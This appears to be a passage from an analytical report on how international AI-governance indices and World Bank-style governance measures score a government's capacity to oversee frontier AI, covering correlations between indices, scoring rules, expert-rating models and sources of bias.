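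| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Stanford and Global Index on Responsible AI | −0.44 |

Two indices that use the same data will agree even if the data are poor, so the high figures at the top are less reassuring than they look. Suppose that two indices each average four indicators, two of which they share, and that all the indicators vary equally and are unrelated to one another. The indices will correlate at 0.5 solely because of the shared indicators. If they share three, the correlation rises to 0.75.

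Puerta Pereira's lists show that the 2024 Oxford Insights index and the IMF index both included government effectiveness, online public services, research spending and mobile phone subscriptions. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, Oxford Insights used the World Economic Forum's survey of executives and the United Nations' telecommunications data, and the IMF also took indicators from both organisations. The correlation of 0.93 therefore partly reflects these shared inputs. It also applies to the old Oxford method, because Levy Yeyati published the comparison a month before the 2025 edition appeared. The Tortoise and Stanford indices overlap too, since both use research papers, patents, supercomputers and private investment.

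Low agreement between indices can be just as misleading. The OECD's Going Digital index, which is separate from the OECD.AI Index, measures how ready a whole society is for digital technology, so a small, rich country where nearly everyone uses online services can rank first. The Tortoise index rewards the absolute size of a country's AI sector, which favours the United States and China. A correlation of 0.05 between the two need not mean that either is wrong, because they measure different things.

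The same reasoning explains many of the odd results for single countries. Estonia ranks 5th in the IMF index and 32nd in Tortoise's, which makes sense for a country with a very good digital government and a small AI industry. India's best and worst ranks across the seven indices are 61 places apart. The United States' ranks differ by only four places in Levy Yeyati's comparison, but Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, reports that the country is in the middle of an annual ranking of democratic and rights-enforcing AI policy. Whitford suggests that it may rank even that high because of laws passed by individual states.

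Levy Yeyati treats differences in definition as one of five structural flaws behind the disagreement, along with data blind spots, time lags, uniform frameworks and political distortions. Calling these differences a flaw seems too harsh on the indices whose producers state their question clearly. The weak agreement between the innovation components is better evidence of error, although Levy Yeyati points out that different data sources can lower the correlation even between similar measures.

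A researcher can learn about accuracy from a correlation only if the two measures cover the same capacity, countries and year, and share no data. For oversight of frontier AI, a researcher could compare official records of completed model tests with the judgement of outside evaluators who had not seen those records. None of the correlations in Levy Yeyati's comparison comes close to meeting these conditions, because none of the seven indices was built around a government's ability to examine or restrain a model.

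## Two 2026 indices that try to score practice as well as rules

Two indices published in 2026 come closer to measuring practice, because researchers look for signs that governments have used their rules. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers human rights in 135 countries, and the World Internet Conference's assessment covers frontier AI in 24. A country can still earn much of the credit in both with documents.

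### How the Global Index scores a law and its implementation

The Global Center on AI Governance, based in South Africa, publishes the Global Index, with funding mainly from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry. More than 160 people in the countries it covers gathered and reviewed the evidence, using documents in the original languages. Governments had no say in whether the index included their country.

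Researchers for the Global Index on Responsible AI assess 17 policy topics, such as children's rights, transparency, public procurement and AI safety. On each topic they first look for a framework, meaning a law, policy, strategy or guideline that addresses AI's effects in that area. They then look for up to three initiatives that put each framework into practice. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the index's methodology paper, lists the points available on each topic.

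| Evidence on one topic | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Type of document (a draft earns 1, a guideline 7) | 12 |
| The framework applies across sectors | 1 |
| The government consulted outsiders when drafting it | 1 |
| It provides for an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring | 1 |
| It covers the main themes of the topic | 1 |
| Initiatives, at 2 points each | 6 |
| Total | 22 |

A perfect framework that nobody has acted on earns 16 of the 22 points, or 73 out of 100, while a government with three working programmes but no framework earns 6 points, or 27. Binding force counts for little, because where a type of document can be either binding or voluntary, the binding version earns only one extra point. A budget provision in a strategy earns a quarter of a point.

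The 55 percent implementation rate that Adams and colleagues report is separate from these scores. The rate was 45 percent in the Global South. These figures are generous because a single initiative of any kind was enough for a country to count as implementing its framework on a topic, but they also miss work that governments did not publicise. Some topics, including transparency, fell below the average. More countries have a framework on transparency than on any other topic, but in 60 percent of those countries the researchers found no sign that it was operating.

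### Whether a workshop is implementation

Much of the implementation the researchers did find was training. They recorded 691 activities in the 104 countries with at least one active framework.

| Type of activity | Countries with at least one |
|---|---|
| Training courses and workshops | 70 |
| Independent oversight bodies | 28 |
| Standards or certification | 23 |
| Monitoring and evaluation systems | 22 |
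| Advisory processes with several kinds of stakeholder | 16 |

Each of these earns 2 points, so a government that holds three workshops on a topic gets 6 points for initiatives, while one that sets up a single oversight body gets 2.

For some of the 17 topics, such as AI literacy, reskilling, and the skills of public servants, a workshop is exactly what the policy calls for. A government that promised to train its judges and then trained them has kept its promise. But a redress framework is meant to let people challenge decisions that an AI system made about them, and a workshop on complaints handling doesn't give them a way to do that. Adams and colleagues seem to agree, since they call training useful but short-term and no substitute for lasting institutions, but the scoring doesn't reflect that view.

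The levels of evidence alone do not determine which initiatives should count. A workshop is an activity, which is normally stronger evidence than the existence of a body, and the oversight body may have no staff. But an activity should count only if it is the one the rule exists to bring about. If a law requires safety tests of frontier models, the relevant activity is testing. A course that teaches officials how to test is a resource, and a seminar on the importance of testing is neither. An assessor could note which duty in the framework each initiative fulfils and give no points where there is none. The survey data and scoring code for the Global Index are public, so anyone could rescore it this way.

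### How one broad law raises a rank

A single law can serve as the framework for many topics in this index, so broad legislation can raise a country's score a lot. The EU AI Act is the clearest case. Adams and colleagues counted 76 gains in enforceability between the 2024 and 2026 editions, where a gain means that a country acquired binding rules on a topic. The Act accounts for 51 of them, spread over the 21 EU member states in the index.

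Fifteen of the top 20 countries are EU members. Latvia ranks 9th and Bulgaria 15th, ahead of Japan (24th) and the United States (27th). Adams and colleagues attribute much of the members' strong performance to EU regulations, which they accepted as national frameworks on 10 of the 17 topics. However, they assessed implementation only at the national level, so each member gets credit for the text of the AI Act but not for the European Commission's enforcement of it. There was also little to enforce during the study, because the researchers stopped collecting evidence on 30 September 2025 and the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied only since 2 August.

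Peru is a more extreme example. Its official gazette published an AI decree covering 13 topics on 9 September 2025, three weeks before the cutoff. Peru ranks 34th, three places above South Korea.

The Kyrgyz Republic also scores above South Korea and Singapore. The published scores show where its lead comes from.

| Points towards the final score | Kyrgyz Republic | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
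| Government policy | 32.9 | 25.5 | 22.1 |
| Civil society engagement | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Enabling conditions | 17.5 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| Deduction for documented government misuse of AI | −2.2 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Final score | 51.64 | 47.69 | 45.21 |

The two richer countries are well ahead on enabling conditions, which are general measures such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and digital skills. The Kyrgyz Republic overtakes them mainly on government policy and partly on civil society. Its Digital Code, dated 31 July 2025, requires risk assessments of AI systems and lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. The Code probably explains a good part of the lead, though the pillar scores do not separate its effect from that of other Kyrgyz policies. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force only in January 2026, too late for any enforcement under it to count.

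The Kyrgyz score can still be right, because the index measures rights-based governance, and a right to contest a machine's decision helps citizens if the courts uphold it. The Kyrgyz lead over South Korea comes entirely from two of the index's five subject areas, one on inclusion and diversity and the other on ethics and sustainability. South Korea is slightly ahead on trust and safety, the area closest to frontier oversight. But that area covers safety and security rules, redress, impact assessments and AI-generated misinformation, none of which shows whether officials could examine a frontier model.

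Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They note that the index does not assess whether governance measures achieve their aims, and they advise reading the scores alongside the underlying evidence. A user interested in oversight capacity could use the dataset's records of oversight bodies and ignore the ranks.

### How the World Internet Conference assigns its tiers

The World Internet Conference published its assessment from Beijing in November 2026. The writers came from the Conference and three Chinese institutions: Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng Yi of Renmin University led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The many contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and the safety organisation SaferAI.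 These affiliations matter because the assessment includes China among its 24 countries and counts documents from AI companies as evidence.

Researchers answered 130 yes/no questions about each country, using laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026 and official actions since January 2024. The questions are grouped into 22 indicators, and a set of rules for each indicator turns the answers into a tier, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. The Conference calls Tier S or A a "relatively stable" arrangement. It doesn't add the tiers into an overall score, so a country cannot make up for ignoring incidents by writing more standards. It also warns against reading the results as a ranking of countries or a judgement of their capacity.

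The assessment has an explicit rule that adopting a measure is not the same as implementing it. The easiest routes to Tier A show that this rule matters more for some indicators than for others.

| Indicator | What is enough for Tier A | Countries in Tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Standards (1.4) | A national AI standard, a seat on the international AI standards committee, and a public standards plan | 16 |
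| Risk monitoring (4.1) | An official body with the task, a risk report, and one official warning | 16 |
| International participation (6.1) | Taking part in a multilateral forum, a seat on the same standards committee, and hosting a conference | 14 |
| Incident reporting (3.2) | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a record of an incident received or handled | 6 |
| Registration and audit (4.2) | A public register of AI systems, and an audit or inspection | 6 |
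| Deployment control (2.4) | An approval or filing rule, a procedure for suspending systems, and an actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction | 5 |

A government can reach Tier A on standards and on international participation with documents, membership and attendance. The national standard may be an exact copy of an international one, and the same committee seat counts towards both indicators. Risk monitoring requires somebody to write a report and issue a warning, which is real work, but no one has to act on either. The last three indicators in the table require a record that an authority acted on a particular system or incident, and far fewer countries qualify.

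Records of action are scarcer than documents, but by less than the factor of three that the six indicators in the table suggest. Nine of the full 22 indicators require a record that an authority or a court dealt with a specific product or case, or that the country held an exercise. On average, 7.4 of the 24 countries reach Tier A or S on those nine, compared with 10.6 on the other 13. (The Conference gives exact counts for half of the indicators, and the others follow from its percentages.)

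The main exception is indicator 1.1, on laws and policies. To reach Tier A, a country needs at least one AI rule and at least one penalty, prohibition, investigation or regulatory meeting about a specific AI product. Thirteen countries have both. By contrast, a permanent body, binding rules for the government's own use of AI and a training programme would be enough for Tier A on indicator 1.3, which includes willingness to govern, but only seven countries reach it. Governments seem slower to write rules for themselves than for others, which fits the Global Index's finding that only 18 percent of its countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

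### Where a form outranks a response

More strangely, the lower tiers for incident reporting can rank a country that has only a reporting channel above one that has published a record of handling a real AI incident. The channel alone qualifies for Tier B. A country with such a record but no AI-specific channel or duty gets Tier C, and can rise to Tier B only if its officials have also responded to an incident listed in a public database.

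This ranks the two countries from the start in the wrong order for a measure of capacity. Country A, which has a reporting law and an empty office, gets Tier B for its law. Country B has a trained cybersecurity team that already investigates AI failures, but its general reporting channel does not count unless it explicitly mentions AI, so it would probably get Tier C, or Tier D if it published nothing about its cases.

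Deployment control is scored similarly. Suppose a government uses general emergency powers to take a dangerous model off the market, but it has no approval, mitigation or suspension rules for AI, and its companies publish nothing about access controls. The country falls into Tier D despite the order. A country with an approval rule it has never used gets at least Tier C.

The designers may have wanted to reward lasting arrangements over one-off reactions. That is a reasonable aim, because a government that improvised once may not manage it again. But the rules could still serve that aim if they kept requiring both a procedure and a case for the top tiers, and scored a procedure alone and a case alone equally below that.

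### Which actions count, and whose

Indicator 1.1 is easier to satisfy than it looks, because the action can concern any AI product, not only a frontier model. Decisions by data-protection, consumer-protection and competition authorities qualify. A country reaches Tier A if it has one binding AI rule for any sector and a privacy regulator opens an investigation into a shop's facial-recognition cameras.

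Such a case still shows that an authority can open an investigation into an AI company and perhaps get answers from it. But a privacy regulator can establish that a company collected photographs unlawfully without being able to tell whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. An index of oversight capacity should record what kind of system the action concerned and what the authority had to find out, and give full credit only where the case required a judgement about a general-purpose model's capabilities or safeguards.

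Indicator 2.3, which covers red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), has a different problem. A country reaches Tier A if domestic institutions have published both red-team results for specific models and test results for whole systems or agents. One detailed system card, the document a company publishes with a model, could contain both. So a country can reach Tier A because a developer has its headquarters there, even if no official has ever tested a model. It would then need only some arrangement for assessing systems before deployment to reach Tier S.

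The same rule rightly gives credit to a country whose public institute tests foreign models. But the tier does not show which of the two a country has, and the difference matters most when a government and a developer disagree about a model. Recording who ran each test would solve this with almost no extra work, since the researchers already record who published each piece of evidence.

### The advantage of publishing

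The Conference's researchers answer "No" when they find no evidence in the sources they searched. They state that this doesn't mean an arrangement is absent, but the tier rules treat missing evidence and a missing arrangement alike. A government that posts its inspection reports online therefore gets credit that it wouldn't get for carrying out the same inspections in private.

This bias is probably worse for frontier AI than for most subjects. An institute that tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon has good reasons to keep its results secret, and a developer may grant access only on that condition, so some of the most relevant work could be the least visible. The Conference added to the bias by considering the availability of public information when it selected the 24 countries.

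The Global Index has the same weakness, and Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that differences in what governments publish may affect the results. In one part of the index, though, openness lowers a country's score. The researchers searched for credible reports that governments had deployed AI in ways that threaten human rights, such as mass biometric surveillance, and reduced the scores of the 35 countries where they found any. Turkmenistan had no deduction, while the Netherlands lost a tenth of its score, which moved it from first place to fifth.

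Adams and colleagues warn that detection bias may affect this measure, because misuse of AI is easiest to detect in the most transparent countries. The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms and scores 58 for civil society engagement, compared with 3 for Turkmenistan. The Dutch government may well misuse AI less than the Turkmen government, and Dutch journalists and campaigners may simply find a larger share of the misuse that occurs.

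A better method would separate "no" from "not found". Researchers would answer "no" only when they had positive evidence of absence, such as a statute that gives no agency the power in question or an official statement that no inspections have taken place. Questions without evidence either way would stay unknown, and the index would publish the range of tiers that the unknown answers allow. For example, a country with a reporting channel and a legal duty to report, but no published incidents, would appear as "B to A" for incident reporting because its channel may have received some. Secretive governments would have wide ranges, which would show readers how little outsiders know about them.

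## Choosing between legal texts, expert opinion and records of practice

An assessor who finds no published record of an inspection can use other sources. A statute may show whether any office had the power to inspect, experts may have a view of how well that office works, and the companies it supervises can describe how it treated them. The World Bank has used all of these sources to compare countries, and other researchers have examined its methods closely, so its indices are a good guide to how far an assessor can trust each kind of evidence.

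### An imaginary company under real rules

Doing Business was the World Bank's annual ranking of business regulation, which the Bank discontinued in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data. It was based on what the rules would require of an imaginary company. According to *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), a post by the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia, the ranking covered 189 countries and relied mainly on lawyers, judges and notaries. The Bank gave them the same case in every country, such as a domestically owned company that wants to build a warehouse in the country's largest business city. They listed the procedures the company would have to complete, with the time and official fees for each.

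The Bank then scored each answer by where it fell between a worst and a best value. In an invented example, if the worst value for a building permit were 375 days and the best were 25, a country where the procedures took 200 days would score 50 out of 100.

The main advantage of this method is that it makes scores comparable across countries. Real warehouses differ in size, ownership and location, but the method uses the same imaginary warehouse in Lagos and Oslo, so a difference in score should come from the rules.

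An AI index could borrow the idea. Its researchers might describe a developer whose newly released model turns out to help with attacks on power grids, then ask lawyers in each country which office could order the developer to withdraw it, under what power and how quickly. This would be better than counting AI laws, because the lawyers could also point to general powers, such as the export controls the United States used in June 2026.

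But the answers would describe only what the law allows. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Doing business in a deals world*, explain that Doing Business measured what would happen if officials applied the existing rules as written. The case for reforming rules on this basis assumes that companies get their permits by following the rules and that agencies do the required checks before granting them. Kar and colleagues call this case "doubly false" because both assumptions often fail.

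### Why strict rules turn into deals

The World Bank also runs Enterprise Surveys, which ask companies about their experience, including how long they waited for permits. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compares these reports with the legally required times and costs in Doing Business. Kar and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that Doing Business did not accurately describe a country's business environment.

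*Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), an earlier study of African companies, shows the size of the mismatch most clearly. It found that the Doing Business indicators were virtually uncorrelated with what companies reported. Knowing that one country's official procedure was longer than another's would have told a reader almost nothing about where companies actually waited longer.

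Companies in the same country also had very different experiences of the same rule. Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues found that these differences were larger than those between country averages. The invented figures below illustrate this pattern.

| | Official time | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 180 days | 20 days | 90 days | 310 days | 140 days |
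| Country Q | 90 days | 15 days | 80 days | 250 days | 115 days |

The two countries' averages are 25 days apart, but the fastest and slowest companies within each country are more than 200 days apart, so a company's speed depends far more on the company itself than on its country.

Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues explain the spread by distinguishing rules, which treat everyone in the same position alike, from deals, which are official decisions about one company that the company can influence with a bribe or political connections. Strict rules make compliance expensive, so companies have reason to look for a way round them, and officials can offer one where enforcement is weak. Companies then avoid some of the official cost but pay for the deal, while those without money or connections may face the full procedure. The gap between law and practice was wider where the formal burden was heavier.

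If the same holds for AI, an index of legal texts will be most misleading about countries that combine strict statutes with weak agencies. When a law requires a safety test before every release, officials in these countries can waive it for some developers. A developer that employs thousands of people in the capital might get approval in a week, while a foreign competitor waits for months.

An authority that approves a model within a week may be efficient, or it may never have examined the model, so an assessor would have to see what the officials did in that week. Comparing how the authority treated two developers in similar circumstances would also help, because Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues found that companies perceive implementation as more consistent where institutions are more capable.

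The comparison with surveys is somewhat unfair to Doing Business. The imaginary company had a particular size and location, while the surveys covered a mixture of companies and projects, so the results would have differed somewhat even if officials had followed every rule. Companies that gave up before applying for a permit also had no waiting time to report. These differences could weaken the correlation, but they are unlikely to explain why it almost disappeared, or why companies facing the same rule had such different experiences.

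### How the Worldwide Governance Indicators combine opinions

The Worldwide Governance Indicators use opinions about how governments work to measure six aspects of governance, from political stability to control of corruption, in more than 200 economies. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists 35 sources for the indicators' latest version, of which 14 are surveys of households or companies and 21 are expert assessments.

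Supporters of using opinion mainly argue that corruption and similar problems leave few documents behind. Opinions can also reveal that courts intimidate people who have equal rights on paper. A government can change a statute to raise its index score more easily than it can change the minds of thousands of respondents.

Combining the sources is difficult because they use different scales and some are more accurate than others. The Bank handles this with a statistical model:

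y(i,j) = a(j) + b(j)[g(i) + e(i,j)]

Here y(i,j) is the score that source j gives to country i, and g(i) is the country's true level of governance, which nobody can observe. The error e(i,j) includes ordinary mistakes and the error that arises when a source measures only part of the concept, such as corruption among elected officials but not civil servants. The constants a(j) and b(j) convert governance into the source's own units, since one agency may spread its marks evenly from 0 to 10 while another rarely gives less than 6. On the model's scale, the average country is at about 0 and nearly all lie between −2.5 and 2.5.

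To estimate g, the Bank reverses the conversion for each source and takes a weighted average of the results. Each source's weight depends on its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its typical error. The example below uses two invented sources and two invented countries.

| | Expert agency (0 to 10) | Company survey (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of an average country, a | 5 | 50 |
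| Points per unit of governance, b | 2 | 10 |
| Typical error, in units of governance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 4 | 1 |
| Country X | 7.4, which converts to 1.2 | 56, which converts to 0.6 |
| Country Y | 6.2, which converts to 0.6 | 56, which converts to 0.6 |

The model also gives a precision of 1 to its starting assumption that any country is average, so the precisions add up to 6. The agency's weight is therefore 4/6 and the survey's is 1/6. The starting assumption has the remaining 1/6, which moves the estimate towards 0. The final estimate is 0.9 for country X and 0.5 for country Y.

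The margin of error for a 90 percent interval is 1.64 divided by the square root of the total precision, or 0.67. X's true level probably lies between 0.23 and 1.57, and Y's between −0.17 and 1.17. Although X has the higher score, the intervals overlap too much to conclude that X is better governed.

The real indicators have more sources and smaller margins of error, but the same caution applies. In the 2024 data, 55 to 69 percent of country pairs differ significantly, depending on the indicator, and the rest can't be ranked reliably.

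Changes over time are even harder to detect. On average across the six indicators, 54 percent of countries had higher scores in 2024 than in 2004, and 46 percent had lower scores. But only about 7 percent of all countries rose enough for their intervals for the two years not to overlap, and about 6 percent fell that much. If 20 years of data from 35 sources show so few clear changes, newspapers should not make much of a country's five-place rise in an AI ranking over one year.

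### What the critics objected to

The indicators have attracted criticism for about two decades, some of it about definitions. Melissa Thomas argued in 2010 that the Bank had never shown that the indicators had construct validity, meaning that a score measures the concept it is named after. Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, who created the indicators, replied that construct validity was not a useful test for the indicators and that Thomas had not shown that they failed it.

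Their reply is reasonable for someone who wants a rough picture of how well governments work. It would be a poor defence of a score for AI oversight, because a user of that score may need to know whether a particular office can examine a particular model. If the experts were rating the government's general competence instead, the user could draw the wrong conclusion about that office from a plausible score.

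Also in 2010, Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack found that the six indicators move together so closely that it is hard to tell whether they measure six things or one. Jiang and colleagues argue that some of this correlation is real because, for example, a stable country can make policy more effectively. But they acknowledge that their revision raises the correlation mechanically by letting a single survey question count towards two indicators. An AI index faces the same risk if it asks the same experts to rate a country's access to models, technical judgement, legal powers and incident response. An expert with a good general impression of the country may give it high marks for all four.

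Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in 2007 that the opinions themselves are biased. Many of the sources reflect the views of businesspeople, who may mark a government down for taxes or regulation they dislike. Recent economic growth may also produce a halo effect, in which respondents assume that a government is competent because the economy is doing well. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi answered that the evidence for these biases was unconvincing, and that household surveys, whose respondents are mostly not business owners, gave similar results to surveys of companies.

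This bias could be worse for AI. Nearly everyone who has dealt with a frontier AI authority works for the government or for a company that the authority supervises. The halo could come from a country's AI industry, leading experts to credit officials with skills that belong to the country's companies.

In a 2006 study for the OECD, Christiane Arndt and Charles Oman objected that the sources' errors are probably related, because experts read the same reports and each other's ratings. The model treats these errors as independent. If a second agency copied the first agency's scores in the example above, the model would count the copy as new evidence, although it adds no information. The estimate for country X would rise from 0.9 to 1.02, and its margin of error would shrink from 0.67 to 0.52.

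Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi tested whether commercial rating agencies copy one another by comparing how well the agencies agreed among themselves and with surveys of companies. Copying should have made the agencies agree much more with each other than with the surveys, but the difference was small. This is good evidence against outright copying, but weaker evidence against errors that come from a country's reputation, because company managers and rating agencies can both believe the same mistaken story about a country. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024) returned to the problem of correlated errors nearly two decades later in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, so they apparently did not consider it settled.

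Arndt and Oman also criticised comparisons over time. The old model set the world average at zero every year, so a country that improved at the same rate as every other country appeared not to have improved. Kaufmann and his co-authors replied that world averages had barely changed.

### What the 2025 revision changed

The revision fixes the problem with comparisons over time fairly well. Jiang and colleagues now hold each source's conversion and weight constant and let the world average change. They recalculated every score back to 1996 and found a statistically significant rise in regulatory quality and government effectiveness. They also added a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 represents an imaginary country with the lowest possible marks from every global source and 100 represents one with the highest.

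The revision only partly addresses related errors. It excludes expert assessments that explicitly draw on existing data, but acknowledges that experts' judgements may still overlap. It also excludes ratings from any single national government, including an American report on human trafficking. An AI index could likewise exclude ratings from governments that host frontier developers.

Jiang and colleagues recalculated the scores without each of the 35 sources in turn, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.96 or higher. Weighting all the sources equally gave correlations of at least 0.97. These tests show that no single source or weight drives the results. They can't reveal an error that most of the sources share, because removing one would leave the error in the rest.

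Some definitions also changed when Jiang and colleagues removed 27 political indicators, such as those on the right to assemble and satisfaction with democracy. They did so because they found weak evidence of a link to economic outcomes, or because the concepts were too broad or outside a government's control. The scores hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 between the old and new versions. But the right to assemble matters to people whether or not it raises incomes, so the choice supports Thomas's point that a score's meaning depends on decisions most users never see.

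Two features of the method would not work well for AI. The model estimates each source's error from how closely it agrees with the others. This requires at least three independent sources, and few countries have three independent assessments of their frontier AI oversight. The Bank also carries old survey results forward until new ones arrive, which is safe when opinions change slowly. But opinions about an AI institute could be badly out of date within a year if its best evaluators had left or if new models had become too capable for its tests.

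### Correcting for strict and lenient experts

Two experts can see the same thing and rate it differently. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has the most developed method for dealing with this. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem this way: "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'" About five of V-Dem's more than 4,200 country experts independently rate each country in each year. One question is whether people are free from political killings, on a scale from 0 (not respected by the authorities) to 4 (fully respected).

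In their model, each expert perceives the true level with some error, then chooses a category by comparing that perception with personal thresholds. For example, an expert chooses category 3 if the perceived level falls between that expert's thresholds for categories 3 and 4. The model estimates each expert's thresholds and reliability, and gives more weight to the more reliable experts.

Suppose two experts, each rating a different country, judge how well its government can test a frontier model without the developer's help. Both perceive a level of 0.8, but one requires 1.0 before choosing category 3 and the other requires only 0.5. The stricter expert's country gets a 2 and the other country gets a 3, although the experts think the two governments are equally capable. Averaging the ratings of five experts per country would not solve this if one country's experts are generally stricter.

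Researchers can detect such differences only if experts rate some of the same cases. V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, and others to rate several countries for a single year. It also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate. If the strict expert gives an imaginary testing office a 2 and the lenient expert gives it a 3, the model estimates different thresholds for them and adjusts their other ratings. Vignettes need testing too. V-Dem replaced about 20 percent of them in 2018 because experts had ranked them inconsistently.

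If five experts give a country the same mark for 60 years, the model counts the whole period as one observation, because the experts probably judged it as a block. Counting each year separately would make them appear far more reliable than the evidence justifies. An AI index that asked the same people every year would need a similar rule, since many of them would repeat last year's answer.

Pemstein and colleagues state that the model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in thresholds, which matters a good deal for AI. The model can correct for an expert who is generous to every country, because that expert will be generous to the vignettes too. But if an expert is generous only to the authority that approves their employer's AI models, they may rate the imaginary offices in the vignettes fairly, and the model will not correct their biased rating of the real one.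 If several experts on a country share the bias, their agreement will make the estimate look more certain.

An index could test for this bias with pairs of vignettes that differ in a single detail. Both might describe an office with the same staff and tests, but in one version the office has delayed a company's release. If experts with ties to developers rate that office as less competent, and independent experts do not, the first group's ratings of real offices should be checked for the same bias. The index should also publish results separately for experts with and without such ties. The World Internet Conference's contributors include company staff, which shows how hard it is to assemble a panel without such ties.

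### How Business Ready separates law from practice

Business Ready, which replaced Doing Business, assesses rules and practice separately. It covers ten topics in the life of a company, from registration to insolvency. The World Bank's *General Methodology* divides each topic into three pillars. The table applies these pillars to starting a company and, as a suggestion, to reporting AI incidents.

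| Pillar | Starting a company | A possible equivalent for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory framework | Quality of the rules on registration | A duty on developers to report serious incidents |
| Public services | Online registration and clear public information | A working reporting channel and trained investigators |
| Operational efficiency | Time and cost of registering | Time from a report to a finding and a fix |

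Nearly all the indicators in the regulatory pillar are de jure, while those in the public services and operational efficiency pillars are mostly de facto. Among the levels of evidence, public services are closest to bodies and resources, and operational efficiency is closest to activity. The Bank collects data on rules and services from specialists, and data on efficiency largely from Enterprise Surveys of companies. Each topic's score is the average of its three pillar scores.

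Surveying companies takes far more work than consulting lawyers. Asia-Plus' *World Bank assesses global business climate* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition drew on nearly 5,000 local respondents and 58,000 companies in 101 economies, or roughly 50 respondents and 570 companies per economy. The World Bank took from 2023 to 2026 to complete its first full global cycle of Enterprise Surveys, which covers 164 economies.

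In the first edition, from 2024, the 50 economies averaged 65.5 out of 100 for their regulatory framework and 49.7 for public services, according to the World Bank's *Implementation gaps hinder business climate in 50 economies* (2024). Nearly all of them scored higher on rules than on services.

The newest edition, the World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* (2025), covers 101 economies. Their average score for operational efficiency was 10 percent lower than for regulatory framework, according to Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*. The gap was much larger in some countries, including Ghana, which scored 69 for its rules and about 25 percent lower, 52, for efficiency, and a World Bank official told MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, that investors take this gap into account. The Philippines ranked in the top quarter for rules, near the middle for services and in the bottom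 fifth for efficiency, according to the Inquirer's *Ease of doing business*.

A high overall score can also hide a gap. Azerbaijan ranked first in the world for financial services with 87.2 points. AzRanking's *World Bank’s Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan’s financial services* gives its pillar scores as 94.1 for rules, 89.8 for services and 77.5 for efficiency. The country may well deserve its rank, but its rules are clearly the strongest part of its score.

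These gaps need careful reading because the pillars do not share a natural unit. If the Bank set an easier standard for good rules or a tougher one for short waiting times, the average gap would grow even if no country's rules or waiting times changed. The Philippine comparison is therefore more reliable than the Ghanaian one, because it compares the country's position among the same economies on each pillar.

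Scores also do not fall steadily from law to services to practice. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2024* found that most economies scored higher for operational efficiency than for the average of rules and public services. It attributes this to companies' resilience to poor public services. In the World Bank's *B-READY 2025 data* on business premises, services again scored far below both rules and efficiency.

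Resilience of this kind helps a company that needs a warehouse. In AI oversight, it could mean that developers release their models on time because nobody is examining them. An index of oversight therefore can't count a smooth experience for companies as evidence of success, and has to record what the authority did before the models were released.

### What suits frontier AI

Only a handful of developers build frontier models, so an assessor cannot survey hundreds of companies. The assessor could approach every developer, but their answers would be hard to anonymise and they have an interest in the result. For example, a developer may praise a regulator because it asks few questions. A developer's account is most useful for checking the authority's. If an institute reports that it tested a model before release, the developer can confirm which version it provided, for how long and with which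 safeguards switched off.

A shortage of people also limits expert opinion. V-Dem uses five experts per country, but in most countries it would be difficult to find five for frontier AI, and there may not be five who know the institute's work and have no ties to it or to a developer. If an assessor can find only two, it is better to publish both judgements with their reasons than to average them into a score that looks precise.

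Legal texts are available almost everywhere, so it makes sense to start with them and then look for records of each power in use. Expert opinion can then fill gaps in the documents, such as whether staff feel free to contradict a developer. When the sources conflict, a verified record of a test or order should normally outweigh both the statute and expert opinion.

| Evidence | Cost | Main biases | When it suits frontier AI |
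|---|---|---|---|
| Legal texts, tested on an imaginary case | Low: a few lawyers per country | Overrates strict laws with weak enforcement; may miss informal cooperation | Finding out which office could demand information or stop a release; covering many countries |
| Expert opinion | Moderate: several experts per country, plus vignettes and overlapping ratings | General reputation, shared sources, and ties to developers or governments | Judging independence and skill that leave no public record, if enough experts have no ties |
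| The authority's records of tests, orders and incidents | Moderate to high: access, technical reviewers and sometimes secrecy agreements | Favours governments that publish; a count does not show the quality of the work | Showing that officials have examined a model or acted on a finding |
| Accounts from developers | Low for a handful of frontier developers, high for a broad survey of companies | Commercial interest, fear of the regulator and little anonymity | Checking the authority's records, and comparing how it treats different developers |

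## How governments and index producers distort scores

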